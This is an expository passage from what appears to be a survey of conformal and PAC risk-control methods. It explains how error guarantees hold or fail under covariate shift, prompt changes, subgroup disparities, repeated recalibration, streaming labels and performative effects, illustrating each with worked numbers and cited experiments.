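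The *importance weight* of an input is its probability in deployment divided by its probability in the calibration data. If night photographs make up 50% of deployment inputs and 10% of the calibration data, each has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and every other photograph has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If the developer multiplies each calibration loss by the weight of its input, the expected value of the average is the deployment risk.

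*PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the weights to thin out the calibration set. The method keeps each example with probability w/b, where w is the example's weight and b is the largest weight. In the example, this keeps all of the roughly 100 night photographs and one in nine of the others, leaving about 200. These are a random sample from the deployment mix, so the exact binomial bound applies. With 200 photographs, the bound allows at most 14 misses, or 7%, compared with 8.7% for the original thousand.

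The method needs the weight of every calibration example and the largest possible weight. Developers usually have to estimate these by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from unlabelled deployment inputs. To account for errors in the estimates, Park and colleagues put an interval around each weight. They use the upper end for examples that the prediction set misses and the lower end for the rest, and they allocate half of δ to the intervals.

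One test of this used pictures of 345 kinds of object in six styles, with 50,000 calibration pictures from all the styles, a 10% error limit and a δ of 1 in 100,000.

| Deployed on | Ignoring the change: error | Classes per set | Weight intervals: error | Classes per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All styles | 9.4% | 10.5 | 7.0% | 17.0 |
| Sketches | 14.2% | 13.1 | 7.8% | 40.3 |
| Paintings | 15.9% | 15.4 | 7.6% | 52.8 |
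| Infographics | 36.3% | 36.4 | 7.8% | 216.4 |

The first row shows that the intervals enlarge the sets even when nothing has changed. Replacing the intervals with single estimates made the sets smaller, but the error rate on sketches, paintings and infographics was slightly above 10%. The intervals rely on an assumption about how smoothly the two populations vary, and Park and colleagues had to choose the degree of smoothness by hand.

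Thinning wastes data when only a rare group has a large weight. In *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi (2026) gives the example of a group that makes up 0.05% of the calibration population and 1% of the deployment population. Its weight is about 21, so thinning keeps only about 5% of the calibration set. Pournaderi proves that a threshold computed from all the weighted examples depends mainly on the average weight among the fraction α of deployment cases with the largest weights. At a 5% limit that average is 5.2, so the calibration set is worth roughly a fifth of its size, compared with a twenty-first under thinning. Using all the weighted examples doesn't help with the night photographs, because half of the deployment cases have the largest weight.

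Aldirawi and colleagues derive a weighted method for losses that can rise as well as fall with the threshold. Its margin grows in proportion to the largest weight. If class frequencies change but each class looks the same as before, the developer needs only one weight per class, and *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) puts intervals around those weights. All of the methods fail if the assumption about what stayed the same is wrong. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) offers a statistical check of the covariate-shift assumption, but the check is valid only for large samples.

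### Changes that need new labels

The guarantee can also fail because the system has changed, which weights on the inputs cannot correct. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set a threshold for the language model Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice science questions to limit the error rate among its answers to 10%. When they then prompted the model to reason step by step, the error rate rose from 7.3% to 20.3%, although the questions came from the same source.

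Recalibrating the threshold on labelled answers to the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%. It also lowered the answer rate to 36.0%, from 67.4% with the old threshold.

Recalibration is also the simplest way to handle a new dataset, including in the failed transfers between datasets that Kotte reported. It needs few labels. With δ at 5%, a 10% limit on the error rate requires at least 29 error-free answers, so Llama-3.1-8B answered nothing on a new set of questions after 25 labels. It answered 28% of the questions after 50 labels, 56% after 100 and 70% after 500.

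Random mistakes in the calibration labels mostly make the system more cautious. When Salem and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels, Qwen3-4B's answer rate fell from 85% to 8.5%, because most flips marked a correct answer as wrong. Mistakes that mark wrong answers as correct, such as those of a lenient grader, make the system less cautious and can invalidate the guarantee.

### Groups that do worse than the average

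Even if nothing changes, a limit of α on the average risk allows the risk for a group that makes up a share π of cases to be as high as α/π. With a 10% limit, the predictor can have a 37% error rate on a group that makes up 27% of cases, and it can be wrong on every case in a group that makes up 10%.

Xiang, Yu and Xu (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, found such a gap in gallbladder surgery. The surgeon should have a clear view of certain structures before clipping anything, and an automated system can check the video for this view. Three experts rated each video, and the majority decided whether the view was sufficient. In the training data, 27% of the insufficient videos were *disputed*, meaning one of the three experts had judged them sufficient.

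Xiang and colleagues set a threshold in the standard way, so that the system would confirm at most 10% of insufficient videos on average. In the test, it confirmed 8 of the 39 disputed videos, or 21%. That is a small sample, and a system with a true rate of 10% would confirm 8 or more about 4% of the time.

Theory also gives a reason to expect the gap. If the system confirms 10% of all insufficient videos and 6% of the undisputed ones, it must confirm 21% of the disputed ones. Suppose the developer loosens a better system's threshold until it also confirms 10% of all insufficient videos. If it confirms only 3% of the undisputed ones, it must confirm 29% of the disputed ones. Xiang and colleagues prove that this pattern is general when the raters are a random panel from a larger pool of experts. A highly accurate system ranks videos by the share of experts who would approve them, so the first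 insufficient videos it confirms are the disputed ones.

#### One threshold for all groups

They fix this by testing each group separately at every threshold and certifying a threshold only if all the groups pass. As when Learn then Test controls several risks, each threshold is judged by its largest p-value, so the developer does not have to divide δ among the groups. Every video gets the same threshold, so the system can operate without information on whether experts would disagree about a video.

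With the new threshold, the system confirmed 2 of the 39 disputed videos. The share of sufficient videos that it confirmed on time fell from 35% to 10%. About half of its confirmations were still of insufficient videos, because the limits apply to the share of insufficient videos that it confirms, not to the share of confirmations that are wrong.

Each group needs its own calibration cases, at least 22 if α and δ are both 10%. In the running example, about 100 of the 1,000 photographs were taken at night. The exact bound allows at most 5 misses among those 100, a measured error rate of 5%.

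#### A threshold for each group

If the system can recognise which group a case belongs to, the developer can set a separate threshold for each group, so hard cases don't force a stricter threshold on easy ones. The developer then has to divide δ among the groups. If two groups get 5% each, the limit for the 100 night photographs falls from 5 misses to 4.

Separate thresholds also protect against changes in the mix of groups, because if every group is within the limit, any mixture of them is too. Salem and colleagues calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on a set in which half were hard. With δ at 5%, the error rate under a single threshold exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama-3.1-8B. With a separate threshold for each difficulty level, neither model exceeded the limit in any trial. They defined difficulty by the model's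 own confidence, which could have exaggerated the effect, but the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials when they used another model's confidence instead.

The full method adds a fallback to broader groups and divides δ among all of them. It lowered Qwen3-4B's answer rate from 85% to 48% and the error rate among answers from 7.0% to 1.8%, far below the limit.

The single threshold also appeared to fail in 11% of trials when nothing had changed. Noise in the test set explains this better than the small calibration set, which Salem and colleagues blame, because the exact binomial bound is valid at any calibration set size. When the test set is as large as the calibration set, a rule that truly fails 5% of the time appears to fail in about 12% of trials. Salem and colleagues also did not correct for their search over 100 cut-offs, which may have added some real failures.

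#### Groups that are too small or overlap

*Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (Combes, Coeurjolly and Dervillé, 2026) handles groups too small for their own certificates by limiting a weighted average of the groups' risks, in which rare groups count for more than their share of the data. If night and day have equal weights, a 10% limit on the average rules out risks of 55% at night and 5% by day, but allows 18% at night and 2% by day. The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets.

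*Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives the same kind of average guarantee for each group separately, including groups that overlap, such as night photographs and photographs of animals. It finds that the amount of calibration data in each group limits what is achievable, and so does the need to reconcile the prediction sets of overlapping groups.

### Using the calibration set more than once

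A calibration set of 1,000 photographs has a 9.2% chance of certifying a setting whose true error rate is just above 10%. If the developer responds to each failure by testing again on another 1,000 photographs, the chance of certifying that setting within five attempts is 38%. A developer who recalibrates every week on 1,000 new photographs can have a 62% chance that at least one of the first ten thresholds is unsafe.

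Planning the attempts in advance solves this, because the developer can divide δ among them, as for several networks calibrated on the same data.

Choosing α after looking at the results also raises the chance of failure above δ, as in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues where the failure rate was 14% instead of 10%. A simple fix is to choose α using one half of the data and compute the final guarantee on the other half, as *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (2025) does for a related problem. With 500 photographs left for the second step, the measured error can be at most about 8% under the exact bound, compared with 8.7% for the full thousand.

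Nguyen and colleagues keep all the data and tighten their simultaneous bound from the second section. They resample the calibration set many times to see how much the measured risk varies, and consider only the thresholds that the developer might use. In their experiment with 500 photographs, the tightened bound was on average about one percentage point above the pointwise bound. The resampled version is valid only for large samples.

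E-values also let a developer fix the largest acceptable set size first and then let the data determine the error level for each case, as in *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025). *Backward Conformal Prediction* (2025) develops the same idea. If each miss counts as one divided by the error level promised for that case, the average over all cases is guaranteed to be at most 1. This guarantee, like that of conformal risk control, holds only on average over calibration sets.

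### Recalibrating while labels arrive

Many developers want to update the threshold whenever a new label comes in, without planning the number of updates. The betting method suits this because it allows checks after every example.

Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, give every threshold its own bettor, as adaptive LTT does for its candidates. After each label, the developer moves down from the largest threshold for as long as every bettor along the way has a wealth of at least 1/δ. The proof is the same as in the second section, except that the bettor at λ*, the smallest safe threshold, has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching the wealth of 1/δ that the developer needs to move past λ*.

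They also let the developer choose which photographs to label. The developer labels each photograph with a probability q that can depend on the photograph but never falls below a fixed minimum. A labelled photograph's loss L counts as L/q and an unlabelled one's counts as zero, so the expected value is still the true loss.

Labelling only some of the photographs saves labels when q is higher where the classifier is unsure and lower where it is almost always right. In simulations and on real data, such policies needed fewer labels than simpler ones. A constant q does not help. If q is always 20%, a miss counts as 5, so the bettor has to make smaller bets to avoid going into debt. With no misses and α and δ at 10%, a certificate then takes 114 photographs, of which about 23 are labelled, compared with 22 when every photograph is labelled.

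Hultberg and colleagues give a formula for the margin instead. For losses between 0 and 1 and α up to one half, it is

1.44 √(α(1−α)h/n), where h = 2 ln(1 + log₂(n/m)) + ln(π²/(6δ)),

and m is the number of labels at which the developer plans to start. The first term of h is the price of being right at every later sample size. If α and δ are both 10%, the earliest useful start is at 53 labels, and the margin at 1,000 labels is then 3.4 percentage points. It accepts 66 misses, the same number as the simple Hoeffding bound accepts for a single sample size. A developer who plans to start at 1,000 labels can accept 77 misses there and 896 at 10,000, where the exact bound for a fixed sample size accepts 961.

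They prove that, under mild conditions, no fixed sequence of margins can shrink faster than √(ln ln n / n) and keep this guarantee. Both methods assume all the labels come from the same source as future cases. If the source drifts, old labels can hide the change, and collecting more of them does not help. Hultberg and colleagues have a version for changed data, but it requires known importance weights.

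### When deployment changes the data

A lender's threshold can change how its applicants behave. If people learn which spending patterns lead to a loan, some will adopt those patterns, and the lender's old data will no longer describe them. Researchers call predictions that influence what they predict *performative*. The risk of a threshold is then the expected loss on the population that the threshold produces, which the lender cannot measure before deploying the threshold.

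Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, approach the limit in small steps. The lender starts with a threshold that is certainly safe, such as making no loans. In each round it collects data under the current threshold, λ_old, and may move to a lower threshold, λ, if

measured loss at λ + confidence margin + τ(λ_old − λ) ≤ α.

The last term accounts for the population's reaction, where τ is the largest increase in expected loss that a unit change in the threshold could cause. The margin uses δ divided by the maximum number of rounds, so that with probability at least 1−δ every threshold along the way is safe.

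Suppose a lender plans at most ten rounds with 1,000 applicants each, and α and δ are both 10%. A two-sided Hoeffding margin is then 5.1 percentage points. With τ = 0.5, lowering the threshold by 0.04 uses up another 2 points of α, so the measured loss at the new threshold must be at most 2.9%.

The guarantee depends on τ, which the lender cannot learn from data collected under a single threshold. Li and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the field to choose a large enough value. If τ is too small, the lender can take an unsafe step, and if it is too large, the steps become tiny.

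The method also requires data on whether the applicants the lender refused would have repaid. In the first round the lender makes no loans, so it has no repayment data of its own and would need other records, such as defaults on loans from other banks.

Developers can directly measure how some systems affect the data. If a system chooses actions at random with known probabilities, the developer can calculate how much more or less likely each action would be under a new setting and reweight the old losses to match. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) uses this reweighting to give high-probability guarantees while the system keeps learning. The weights correct only for changes the developer can quantify, not for applicants who change their behaviour in unknown ways.
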